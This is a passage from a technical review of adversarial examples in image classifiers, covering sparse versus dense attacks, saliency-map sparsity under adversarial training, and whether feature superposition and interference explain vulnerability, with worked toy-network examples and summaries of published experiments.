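An example shows why an L1 penalty produces zeros. Suppose two pixels distinguish two classes. The first pixel differs by 0.5 between the classes and the second by 0.4, and a linear network must give the classes scores that differ by 1. It could use only the first pixel, with weights (2, 0), or both, with weights of about (1.22, 0.98). An L∞ attack of size ε changes the score by 2ε in the first network and 2.2ε in the second, so training against it favours the first network, which has a zero in its gradient. An L2 attack of the same size changes the score by 2ε in the first network and about 1.56ε in the second, so training against it favours using both pixels.

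Gong and colleagues' argument relies on a linear approximation for small ε. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* proves a limiting result for two-layer networks with two classes. As the training set and the network grow, and ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks approach one that is as accurate as possible. Of all networks that accurate, the limit has the smallest sum of average L1 gradient norm and a measure of complexity. So when several classifiers are equally accurate, adversarial training tends to produce one with a sparser gradient. The theorem uses a training objective that exactly matches adversarial training only for certain loss functions, though the two gave very similar results on CIFAR-10.

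A network with a sparse gradient map can still be easy to fool with a few pixels. In the linear example, an attacker who can move one pixel by 0.5 changes the score by 1 in the network that uses only the first pixel, but by at most 0.61 in the one that uses both. Training against a dense attack has concentrated the network's sensitivity in the first pixel, which a sparse attack can exploit. A general drop in sensitivity can outweigh this effect, as seems to have happened in Modas's L∞-trained network, which SparseFool needed more pixels to fool.

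A clean map can still be inaccurate. On the robust ImageNet networks in the GRS measurements, a few pixels had far larger predicted effects than the rest. For two of these networks, the gradient predicted that recolouring a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but doing so raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels that stand out most on such a map can therefore be the worst ones to change for lowering the margin.

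### Where attribution does better

An attribution method scores every input, whereas a sparse attack returns a few pixels and gives almost no information about the rest. A gradient map is also the same on every run, while a random search for an attack may return different pixels from each starting point. Repeatability doesn't make the map correct, though, and some attribution methods produce nearly the same map even after the network's weights are randomised.

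Attribution can also guide an attack. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, concentrated a dense attack on the areas their saliency maps highlighted, and greatly reduced the size of the perturbation. However, sparse attacks cannot change some properties of a picture. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a penalty on the number of changes rules out altering the lighting, which affects every pixel. A network could depend heavily on lighting without a five-pixel attack revealing it.

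The two approaches may work best together. After an attack succeeds, one can use the attacked picture as the baseline and compute Shapley values for the margin. Unchanged pixels then score zero, and the changed pixels' scores add up to the total fall in the margin. With five changed pixels, an exact calculation takes only 32 evaluations of the network. In the earlier example with pixels A, B and C, changing A alone was enough, but restoring one pixel at a time couldn't remove B or C. The Shapley values would be 5 for A and 0 for both B and C, so we would know to try A by itself.

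## Why would interference let a few inputs change a decision?

Interference between overlapping features is one possible reason a few pixels can have so much effect on a decision. In a small linear network, we can work out by hand exactly how this would happen.

### The best dense perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues analyse a network with two linear steps. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the input x into a shorter list of activations h, and each class c has a vector w_c that reads its logit from h:

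h = W_e x and z_c = w_c · h

The middle layer is a bottleneck, because h has fewer entries than there are classes. Let y be the correct class and t the class the attacker wants. Adding δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, so the margin of y over t, z_y − z_t, falls by

(w_t − w_y) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_t − w_y)

Here W_eᵀ is the transpose of the encoder matrix, with its rows and columns swapped. Each coefficient gᵢ is how much the margin falls when input i rises by 1.

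Now suppose that the attacker may change every input but must keep the L2 size of δ at or below ε. For vectors of fixed length, the product g · δ is largest when the two point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε g / ‖g‖₂

This is Stevinson and colleagues' Proposition 1. It describes a dense attack, since δ changes every input with a nonzero coefficient.

To see where overlap comes in, look at one input at a time. If vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves the activations (column i of W_e), then

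gᵢ = vᵢ · w_t − vᵢ · w_y

An input's coefficient is its overlap with the target class minus its overlap with the correct class. In the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, each input is evidence for one class, and its direction ends up close to that class's vector. The coefficients therefore come directly from the overlaps between class features.

Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because it holds for any linear classifier, including one whose features are all at right angles. When the features are at right angles, though, only the inputs for y and t have nonzero coefficients, and superposition gives the other inputs some influence too. Elhage and colleagues describe the same difference in terms of weights. Without superposition, the weights from all the inputs to one feature's output are (1, 0, 0,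 0, …), but with it they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is now a small overlap. An attacker can exploit the extra nonzero weights.

### The best sparse perturbation

Proposition 1 doesn't limit how many inputs change or keep each input within its allowed range. Stevinson and colleagues don't derive a sparse version, but the derivation takes only a few more lines.

Suppose the attacker may change at most s inputs, each of which must stay between 0 and 1. Let rᵢ be the room that input i has left in the useful direction. This is 1 − xᵢ if gᵢ is positive and xᵢ if gᵢ is negative. Changing input i can lower the margin by at most

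|gᵢ| × rᵢ

In a linear network the effects of separate changes add up, so the best attack on s inputs picks those with the largest values of |gᵢ| × rᵢ and pushes each to the end of its range. Adding inputs in this order until their total effect exceeds the margin gives the smallest set that lets a given wrong class overtake the correct one. Repeating this for every wrong class and keeping the smallest set gives the minimum. This is the easy single-layer case that Barceló and colleagues identified. A targeted attack can need more changes because the target class has to beat every other class, not only the correct one.

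The closest published result is in *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021), which also keeps every input within its range but limits the L1 size of the perturbation. An L1 limit applies to the total absolute change across inputs, so the best attack ranks inputs by |gᵢ| alone. It moves them in that order, each as far as its range allows, much as SparseFool does, until it reaches the limit. An L0 limit applies only to the number of inputs changed, so how far an input can move matters as much as its coefficient.

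Suppose input A has a coefficient of 2 but can change by only 0.1, while input B has a coefficient of 1 and can change by 1. An attacker who may change one input should choose B, which lowers the margin by 1 instead of 0.2. An attacker with an L1 budget of 0.1 should use it all on A. Which inputs a sparse attack changes therefore depends on the picture's current colours as well as on the network's weights.

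### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent 90% of the time, and the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. The same arrangement can serve as a classifier with five inputs between 0 and 1. Each input is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. The encoder directions and class vectors are the same five unit vectors, spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.309, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.809.

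Initially, input 1 is 0.8 and the other inputs are 0. Class 1 gets a logit of 0.8 and class 2 gets 0.247, so the margin is 0.553. The table shows how much each input can help an attacker switch the decision to class 2.

| Input | Value | Overlap with class 1 | Overlap with class 2 | Coefficient | Largest possible fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.691 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
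| 3 | 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.118 | 1.118 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |

The sparse rule picks input 3. Raising it to 0.5 lowers the logit of class 1 to about 0.396 and raises that of class 2 to about 0.402. The network now chooses class 2, although there is no evidence for class 2. The true label is still class 1, which has evidence of 0.8, compared with 0.5 for class 3. Any value of input 3 above about 0.494 changes the decision, but above 0.8 the true label becomes class 3, so the attacker has to keep input 3 below 0.8.

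Raising input 2 adds real evidence for class 2, but changing the decision this way takes a bigger change. The logits tie when input 2 reaches 0.8, which is also where the evidence for the two classes is equal. Beyond that point class 2 is the correct choice, so this isn't an adversarial example. Lowering input 1 doesn't produce one either, because the logits tie only when input 1 reaches zero and no evidence is left.

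A dense attack on the same picture changes several inputs. The smallest L2 perturbation that ties the two classes while keeping the inputs within their allowed range lowers input 1 by 0.173, raises input 2 by 0.173 and raises input 3 by 0.280. Its L2 size is 0.372, compared with 0.494 for changing input 3 alone. The dense attack therefore combines interference with real changes to the evidence for the two classes, while the sparse attack uses only interference.

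With five dimensions instead of two, the five directions can all be at right angles to each other, and the effect disappears. The coefficients become −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each logit equals the evidence for its class. The decision can then change only when the true label changes. Experiments on small trained networks can test this prediction.

### How crowded must the layer be?

The pentagon is an extreme case, because two dimensions leave five features very little space. Shi and colleagues give a general limit, known as the Welch bound. If M directions of length one share d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring its sign, is at least

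√[(M − d) / (d(M − 1))]

For five directions in two dimensions this is 0.61. For 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions, the sizes in ResNet-18, it is only 0.031.

If a network reached this lower limit and had one input per class, with input 1 again at 0.8, its margin would start at 0.775 or higher. Switching on an unrelated input could lower the margin by at most 0.062 for each unit of that input's value. An attacker who changed only unrelated inputs, keeping each below 0.8 to preserve the true label, would need to change at least 16.

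Weak overlaps like these suit a dense attack much better than a sparse one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis describe an attacker who slightly activates every interfering feature. For example, if 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.03, raising each by 0.1 would add 0.6 to the target's reading. A sparse attacker needs a few large overlaps instead. These may well exist in wide layers, since networks needn't spread their features evenly, but the explanation for dense attacks doesn't automatically extend to sparse ones.

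### What does the changed input reveal?

In the five-feature network, the attack finds a case of interference. Input 3 is evidence for neither class 1 nor class 2, yet it changes the choice between them because its direction overlaps with both of theirs. Comparing the logits before and after the attack shows that about 72% of the fall in the margin comes from suppressing class 1 and the rest from raising class 2.

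The attack doesn't change input 5, although its coefficient is just as large, because input 5 would have to fall to help class 2 and is already at zero. The reverse attack does change it. If input 2 is at 0.8 and the rest are at zero, raising input 5 to 0.5 switches the network's decision to class 1. Finding the overlap therefore requires starting from a different picture.

The attack misses input 4 for another reason. Input 4 overlaps equally strongly with classes 1 and 2, so raising it lowers both logits by the same amount. But if the attacker accepts any wrong class, raising input 4 to 0.5 works as well as raising input 3, except that the network then chooses class 5. An attack that stops at its first success would find only one of the two interfering features.

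Stevinson and colleagues give a three-class example of the same cancellation. Classes 1 and 2 have directions at right angles, and class 3 lies halfway between them. Class 3 overlaps with each by 0.71, but these overlaps cancel in an attack from class 1 to class 2, so class 3's coefficient is zero. If class 3 is turned by 90 degrees, it overlaps with class 1 by 0.71 and with class 2 by −0.71, and its coefficient becomes −1.41. Both networks store three features in two dimensions with overlaps of the same magnitude, but class 3 affects the attack only in the second.

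A more basic problem is that the attack depends only on how the network maps inputs to logits, not on how it represents features in between. We could replace the five-feature classifier's two-dimensional layer with a five-dimensional one in which the features are all at right angles, and give each class a vector that combines the five features, using the overlaps from the pentagon as weights. This network would produce the same logits as the original for every input, so every attack would have the same effect on both, and we couldn't tell them apart without access to the activations. But the new network's features don't overlap. The interference now comes from the class vectors, which someone could have designed that way on purpose.

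### Is the overlap an accident?

In the pentagon, we know input 3 has nothing to do with class 2 because we built the task. In a trained network, a large coefficient could also reflect something useful the network learned. For example, evidence of whiskers should raise "cat" relative to "airplane", so an attack that adds whiskers isn't exploiting interference.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss accidental interference. When features share space, the connections between them must share it too, which creates weights that exist in the network but don't improve its predictions. They mention the hypothesis that these interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples.

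*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes one such weight in a small trained language model that predicts the next piece of a word. The largest direct connection from the piece "IN" to a possible next piece favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse, but it normally does little harm because other parts of the network outweigh it.

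Some of the model's other large weights are useful, including those linking a feature for Chinese text to pieces of Chinese characters. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so size doesn't show which kind a weight is. A sparse attack can't show this either, because it depends on how large an input's effect is, not on why the effect exists.

Comparing separately trained networks may help show whether interference causes an attack's effect. In one small example from Olah and colleagues, two networks trained from different random starting points shared the useful weights but not the interference weights. If an attack's effect appeared in only one of the two, interference would be a more plausible cause. An effect that appeared in both could still come from interference, because Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the training data can push separate networks towards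 the same arrangement of features, so they may share interference too.

### What do nonlinear layers change?

Real networks have nonlinear steps that can filter out some interference. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the five-feature network subtracts 0.45 from every logit and then applies a ReLU. On the original picture, class 1 keeps a reading of 0.35 and all the others drop to zero. Raising input 3 to 0.5 no longer makes class 2 win, because classes 1 and 2 then both have a reading of zero.

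The attack still works, but it needs a larger change. Once input 3 passes about 0.66, class 2 rises above the threshold while class 1 stays below it, and the true label remains class 1 until input 3 reaches 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 would block this attack completely, but stronger filtering also makes the network miss weak features. The network would read zero for any class present on its own with evidence below 0.5.

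Filtering also makes the gradient misleading. On the original picture, class 2 is below the threshold, so small changes don't affect its reading. The gradient therefore reflects only the effect on class 1, and inputs 3 and 4 have the same coefficient of 0.809. But raising input 4 can never make class 2 win, because it pushes class 2 further below the threshold. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem in their own small networks, where gradient attacks worked poorly when the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time. They calculated the best perturbations from the weights instead.

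Even a sophisticated later layer can't always correct for this interference. In the pentagon, adding 0.5 of feature 3 changes the activations in the same way as removing 0.5 of feature 1 and adding 0.309 of feature 2. The attacked input therefore produces the same activations as an input with 0.3 of feature 1 and 0.309 of feature 2, whose true label is class 2. Any later layer has to give both inputs the same answer, so it gets at least one wrong. Shi and colleagues describe a simpler collision, in which three features spaced 120 degrees apart cancel out when all are equally active, leaving the same activations as a blank input.

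When nonlinear layers come before the bottleneck, an input no longer has a fixed coefficient. For deep image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues replace the encoder with the gradient of each logit at the current image. This suits the dense attacks they study, which stay close to the image, but the gradient is much less reliable for the large changes a sparse attack makes. The score |gᵢ| × rᵢ is then useful at most for shortlisting pixels to test.

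Depth also makes the source of an effect harder to find. Gorton and Lewis point out that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can cause more interference. A changed pixel might cause a small error in an early layer that later layers magnify, or it might affect only the final layer, and the set of changed pixels could be the same in both cases.

### Why is a pixel seldom a feature?

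The five-feature example depends on each input being exactly one feature, which isn't true of images. Elhage and colleagues write that the features a network represents are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input". A dog's snout, for instance, is a pattern across many pixels, and whether one dark pixel contributes to it depends on the pixels around it.

Each pixel also contributes to many features. If a network's first layer applies 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, at every position, then each pixel away from the edge contributes to 9 × 64 = 576 activations. A perturbation that changes only a few pixels may therefore change many features.

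Near a given picture, we can write a pixel's coefficient as a sum over features:

gᵢ = Σ_f B_fi × [u_f · (w_t − w_y)]

where B_fi is how much pixel i activates feature f, and u_f is that feature's direction. A large coefficient may come from one strongly interfering feature or from many weak ones. It may also come from ordinary evidence. Using the numbers from the pentagon, suppose pixel P raises feature 3 by 0.618 and pixel Q raises feature 2 by 1. Both pixels have a coefficient of 0.691. P works through interference, while Q simply adds evidence for class 2, and a sparse attack has no reason to prefer one over the other.

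A single pixel's effects can also cancel. A pixel that raises features 3 and 5 equally has a coefficient of zero, even though both features interfere strongly. Some features may respond only when dozens of pixels change together. If the strongest interference comes from a feature that detects fur, a five-pixel attack may never activate that feature and will use something else instead.

One way around this is to search for the smallest number of features to change, rather than pixels. This restores the one-to-one match that the five-feature example relies on, but it requires knowing the feature directions. At the final layer of a classifier, one can read the class vectors from the weights. For earlier layers, Stevinson and colleagues expect researchers to need probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a named property in the activations, or dictionary methods such as SAEs. Any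 errors in the directions these methods find would carry over into the attack.

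## What do small networks with known features show?

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a trained image network, so it's hard to check whether an attack exploited an overlap between them. Researchers have built small networks in which every input is a feature they chose, as in the five-feature example. They can read each feature's direction from the weights, and in some designs they can also recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. The attacks in these experiments are dense, except in one study that combines a few features by hand.

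### Do crowded networks break more easily?

The idea goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks to compress a list of features into a smaller layer and then rebuild the list. An attack on such a network succeeds by making the rebuilt list wrong rather than by changing a predicted class. They made features rarer in the training data, which leads a network to store more of them. They then attacked each network with L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

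Algebra explains part of this. In the pentagon, feature 1's reading responds to the five inputs with weights of 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A dense attack of L2 size ε can move the reading by up to ε times the L2 norm of these weights, which is √2.5, or about 1.58. Without overlap between features, the norm would be 1. If M features spread evenly over d dimensions, the norm is √(M/d), so the squared error an attacker can cause in one reading is proportional to M/d, the number of features per dimension. This calculation ignores the ReLU at the network's output, but it means some rise was inevitable.

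*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* repeats the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present anywhere from 100% to 10% of the time. They used a standard one-step gradient attack, with the same L2 limit of 10% of the average input's length, and vulnerability again rose with superposition. They also ran the original attack, which Elhage and colleagues calculated from the weights, and found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and features per dimension, although the algebra makes that figure less impressive than it looks.

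Making features rarer changes the test data as well as the amount of superposition, so the experiment doesn't isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should work against their result, because when fewer features are present, fewer ReLUs pass the attack's gradient.

In one clear exception to the trend, vulnerability drops when the network stores features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis didn't expect this and don't explain it. The ReLU may be responsible, because it turns negative readings into zero. Raising one feature pushes its opposite's reading below zero, so the ReLU removes the error if the opposite feature was absent.

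The same arrangement could be among the worst at resisting a sparse attack. If a feature is present at 0.8, an attacker can erase its reading with a single change, by raising its opposite to 0.8. In the pentagon, raising the most strongly opposed feature to 0.8 still leaves a reading of about 0.15. A geometry that resists dense attacks may therefore be easy to attack through one input.

### What does adversarial training remove?

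If overlap makes networks vulnerable, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues tested this briefly and found that overlap did fall, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained robust versions of their networks, giving equal weight to clean and attacked inputs. For the same kind of data, the robust networks had fewer features per dimension. In the networks whose overlaps they plotted, mean interference between different features was about half as high with adversarial training.

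Both measurements depend on the lengths of the feature directions as well as the angles between them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the features-per-dimension figure. Shrinking every direction by 29% would halve that figure and the mean interference without removing a feature or changing an angle. Gorton and Lewis describe the geometries of their robust and non-robust networks as strikingly similar, which is what we'd expect if adversarial training had mostly shrunk the weights.

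Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, checked whether features disappear, counting a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. In the same set-up of 100 features and 20 dimensions, robust networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested (each feature absent 78% to 90% of the time), so shrinkage isn't the whole explanation. Elimadi chose this range because both kinds of network drop most features when features are more common, and keep all of them when features are much rarer.

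Elimadi then planted two kinds of features in the data. Thirty were strong, with values of up to 6, and 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. The weak ones represented "non-robust" features, patterns that help on clean data but can be destroyed by a small perturbation. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

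The match is perfect, but the design made any other outcome unlikely. When features are absent 90% of the time, the attack's L2 limit is about 0.9, while a weak feature has a value of about 0.19 when present. The attacker can switch more than 20 weak features on or off at once, but can change a strong feature, whose value is about 5.7, by only a sixth. Because weak features are so easy to fake, a network gains almost nothing from storing them, whether or not their directions overlap.

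Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more than the retained ones, but that calculation first rescales every feature's direction to the same length. The dropped features' directions were originally shorter than 0.01, so they hardly interfered in the actual network.

### Do attacks follow the overlaps?

Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks on the same kind of task as the pentagon example, with up to 90 classes and fewer dimensions than classes. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's decision without changing the correct class, which is the one with the most evidence.

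They compared the perturbations found by PGD, with an L2 limit of 0.2, to the best dense direction that their formula predicts from the overlaps. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they're unrelated. The average similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. Adding a ReLU to the output made no difference in the two larger cases.

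The similarity between attacks and the predicted direction would be high even without superposition, so it is not strong evidence that attacks exploit superposition. PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the margin between two classes is exactly the predicted direction. In an independent replication, attacks on networks without superposition also matched the prediction, although they failed to change the decision. Random perturbations that happened to succeed in the replication had an average similarity to the prediction of 0.64, 0.43 and 0.21 in the three settings, so zero is too low a baseline for a successful attack.

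Attacks that don't compute the gradient are a better test, and they match the prediction less closely. With 90 classes and a limit of 0.1, Stevinson and colleagues found a similarity of 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and 0.55 for Square Attack, a random search. This is relevant to sparse attacks because several of the best ones use random search.

A sparse attack can't closely match a dense direction, because most of its entries are zero. In the pentagon, raising input 3 alone has a similarity of only 0.60 to the best dense direction for moving from class 1 to class 2, even though it works entirely through interference. To test whether a sparse attack follows the overlaps, one would have to compare its support with the inputs that have the largest |gᵢ| × rᵢ, the score from the earlier sparse rule.

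### What happens without compression?

It's more informative to give the layer enough dimensions and see whether the adversarial examples disappear, as they do in the pentagon example. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, and the network's decision changed only when the correct class did.

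They also kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack. The replication used four times as many training steps and a stronger attack.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
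| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

The individual numbers differ by up to 19 percentage points, but accuracy falls with crowding in every column. An uncompressed network can have 92.0% accuracy under attack even with zero successes in 1,000 attempts, because the accuracy figure also counts as errors the inputs that the network got wrong before the attack. It may also count inputs whose correct class really changed.

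Adding classes crowds the layer, but it also changes the task. Shi and colleagues note that the uncompressed control changes the layer's width relative to the number of classes, so it doesn't compare the same overfull layer with and without overlap. No experiment could make that comparison, because a layer with more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles.

In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others during training and let the rest overlap. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. This is the best evidence from the synthetic task that the inputs an attack changes reflect the overlaps inside the network, because the experiment altered one class's geometry and the attacks changed as a result.

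The reverse inference is less reliable. A perturbation may leave an input unchanged because that input's overlaps with the two classes cancel, as they do for input 4 in the pentagon.

### When does an attack transfer to another network?

Two networks can store the same five features in a pentagon but in different orders. The earlier attack, which raises input 3 to 0.5, works because feature 3 points away from class 1. If another network puts feature 3 next to feature 1, the same change raises class 1's logit from 0.8 to 0.955, and the decision stays correct.

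Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the training data can determine the arrangement. They trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of three kinds of data, and compared all 45 pairs of networks for each kind. They then made dense attacks on one network in a pair and tried them on the other.

| Training data | Similarity of the overlaps (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
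|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each class appears independently | 0.18 | 5% |
| Classes come in pairs whose evidence appears together | 0.47 | 33% |
| Classes form a ring, and neighbours tend to appear together | 0.92 | 98% |

They also prove that if one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the two share the same best attacks. This is unsurprising in these linear networks, because two such networks produce identical logits for every input, so any attack on one, including a sparse one, must work on the other. The more interesting result is that correlations in the data were enough to push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement.

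Stevinson and colleagues explain the shared arrangements by proposing that features that often appear together move towards right angles, which keeps them from interfering with each other. The replication found this only when the layer had spare capacity. When capacity was limited, paired features moved towards each other until each pair shared roughly one direction.

Overlap of this kind can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that interference from one strengthens the correct reading of another. For example, if fur and whiskers usually occur together, activating the "fur" feature can help by raising the reading for whiskers. An attack that uses this overlap exploits a useful arrangement of features rather than an accident of how they are stored.

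### An attack built from a few features

The closest thing to a sparse attack on known features is in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, by Wilkinson and Anley of the security company NCC Group. They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on MNIST digits. Most of the neurons turned out to be unused, and the active ones mostly responded to a single digit each, so they served as features that people could inspect. The network splits into two branches after these neurons. One passes the features directly to the final layer, which classifies the digit. The other compresses them into two dimensions and tries to recover them before passing the result to the same final layer. The direct branch classified 95.81% of test digits correctly and the compressed branch 94.34%.

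Nearly 40 features had to share those two dimensions. When Wilkinson and Anley plotted the features' directions, the ones for 5 lay between those for 3 and 0. They predicted that activating a "3" feature and a "0" feature together would produce activations pointing towards 5.

To test this, they added the image that most strongly activates one "3" feature to the image that most strongly activates one "0" feature. The compressed branch classified the result as a 5 with high confidence. The direct branch did not confidently classify it as any digit, though 3 was the most likely. They then hand-drew a combination of a 3 and a 0 in purely black and white pixels. This image activated one feature for 0 and two for 3, and the compressed branch again classified it as a 5.

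The direct branch is a good control because both branches start from the same features and use the same final layer, so the error comes from the compression. Wilkinson and Anley also chose the combination from the feature directions before testing it, which provides stronger evidence than explaining an attack afterwards.

The study has serious limits, however. It gives two examples and no success rate, and the draft still contains placeholders for unfinished graphs. Fitting nearly 40 features into two dimensions makes the representation far more crowded than an ordinary layer. A picture that mixes a 3 with a 0 also has no agreed correct label, so reading it as a 5 isn't clearly an adversarial example in the usual sense. The attack is also sparse only in features, since it changes many pixels.

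Wilkinson and Anley also asked whether large overlaps survive in wider layers. They trained networks to rebuild lists of independent features, using layers of up to about 1,000 dimensions. For each feature, they found the other feature that overlapped with it most and measured how far the angle between the two fell short of 90 degrees. As the layers grew, the average shortfall shrank to about 8 degrees (an overlap of roughly 0.14), but it rose to about 12 degrees (roughly 0.21) in the widest layers. They have no explanation for the rise.

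With overlaps of 0.2, five features at full strength could make an absent sixth appear present, which would be few enough for a feature-sparse attack. But the average covers only each feature's largest overlap, so we don't know whether a feature usually has five overlaps that large.

Unusual combinations of known concepts can cause errors without any attack. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on SCAN, a collection of artificial commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". They estimated a direction for each word by averaging the network's activations at that word, and used the angles between directions to predict which new commands would cause errors. Accuracy was lowest on commands whose words had the closest directions, and rose almost steadily as the angles grew. This correlation doesn't show that close directions cause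 the errors, because a network that has barely learned to tell two words apart will tend to give them similar directions and also make mistakes with them.

### Could a sparse attack recover the overlaps?

The synthetic experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues say they haven't shown that it is necessary.

Changing one input can be enough to create an adversarial example even when no features overlap. Suppose a two-class network has feature directions at right angles but overweights the evidence for class 2 by a factor of 1.5. With evidence of 0.8 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2, the logits are 0.8 and 0.6. Increasing the class 2 input from 0.4 to 0.6 raises its logit to 0.9 and changes the decision, although class 1 still has more evidence.

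Ordinary training can also make a network vulnerable when it has enough dimensions for all its features. In the theory of *Feature Purification* (2020), the features form a basis, so there are never more of them than dimensions. Ordinary training leaves small amounts of many unrelated features in the network's weights, and adversarial training removes them. Before adversarial training, successful perturbations spread across many of these features. If real networks behave this way, a search for a few decisive features would miss most of the weakness.

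None of these studies measured whether an attack that minimises the L0 count recovers the features that interfere. In the linear networks, the smallest set for a given pair of classes can already be worked out by hand using the sparse rule, so running an attack there would mostly test the search algorithm. If a class has several inputs, they end up with nearly the same direction, so the attack might identify the right class but choose among its inputs according to how much further each can change.

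A harder and more useful test would separate inputs from features. One could invent 100 features, each a pattern across hundreds of pixels, and train one network with a narrow layer and another with room for all 100. One could then run the same sparse attack on both and measure how much of the fall in the margin came from features unrelated to either class. If the attack changed nearly the same pixels in both networks, their locations would reveal nothing about superposition, however few pixels it changed.

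## Does the link hold in ordinary image and language models?

In an ordinary network, researchers can read feature directions from the weights only at the last layer, where each class has its own vector. For earlier layers, they have to estimate the directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They have used dense attacks in both cases.

### Do class overlaps predict what an attack does?

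Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on small images. Each transformer has a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the logits. As in their linear networks, each class c has a vector w_c that maps this layer's activations h to the class's logit z_c. They describe each attack by two profiles, each with one entry per class.

The latent-side profile depends only on the class vectors. For an attack from class s to class t, the entry for class c is

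r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

The input-side profile depends on the picture and the perturbation:

a_c = g_c · δ, where g_c = ∂z_c/∂x

It uses the gradient at the original picture to estimate how much δ changes the logit of class c.

Suppose the class vectors are (1, 0) for truck, (0, 1) for car, (−0.6, 0.8) for ship and (0.6, −0.8) for horse. For an attack from truck to car, w_t − w_s is (−1, 1), so r is 1.4 for ship and −1.4 for horse. The attack should therefore also raise the "ship" logit and lower the "horse" logit. Stevinson and colleagues show an attack on a truck picture that had both effects.

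To test the prediction over many attacks, they computed the correlation between the two profiles. They left out classes s and t, whose logits must move in the expected directions for the attack to succeed. The L∞ limit was 2/255, so no colour value changed by more than 0.008.

| Network and pictures | 0.2 dimensions per class | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
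| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| MLP-Mixer, CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's correlation falls from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it falls from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this trend. The two-dimensional CIFAR-10 transformer classifies only 58.7% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one, but the ResNet-50 networks show the same trend with accuracies of 94.5% to 97.2%.

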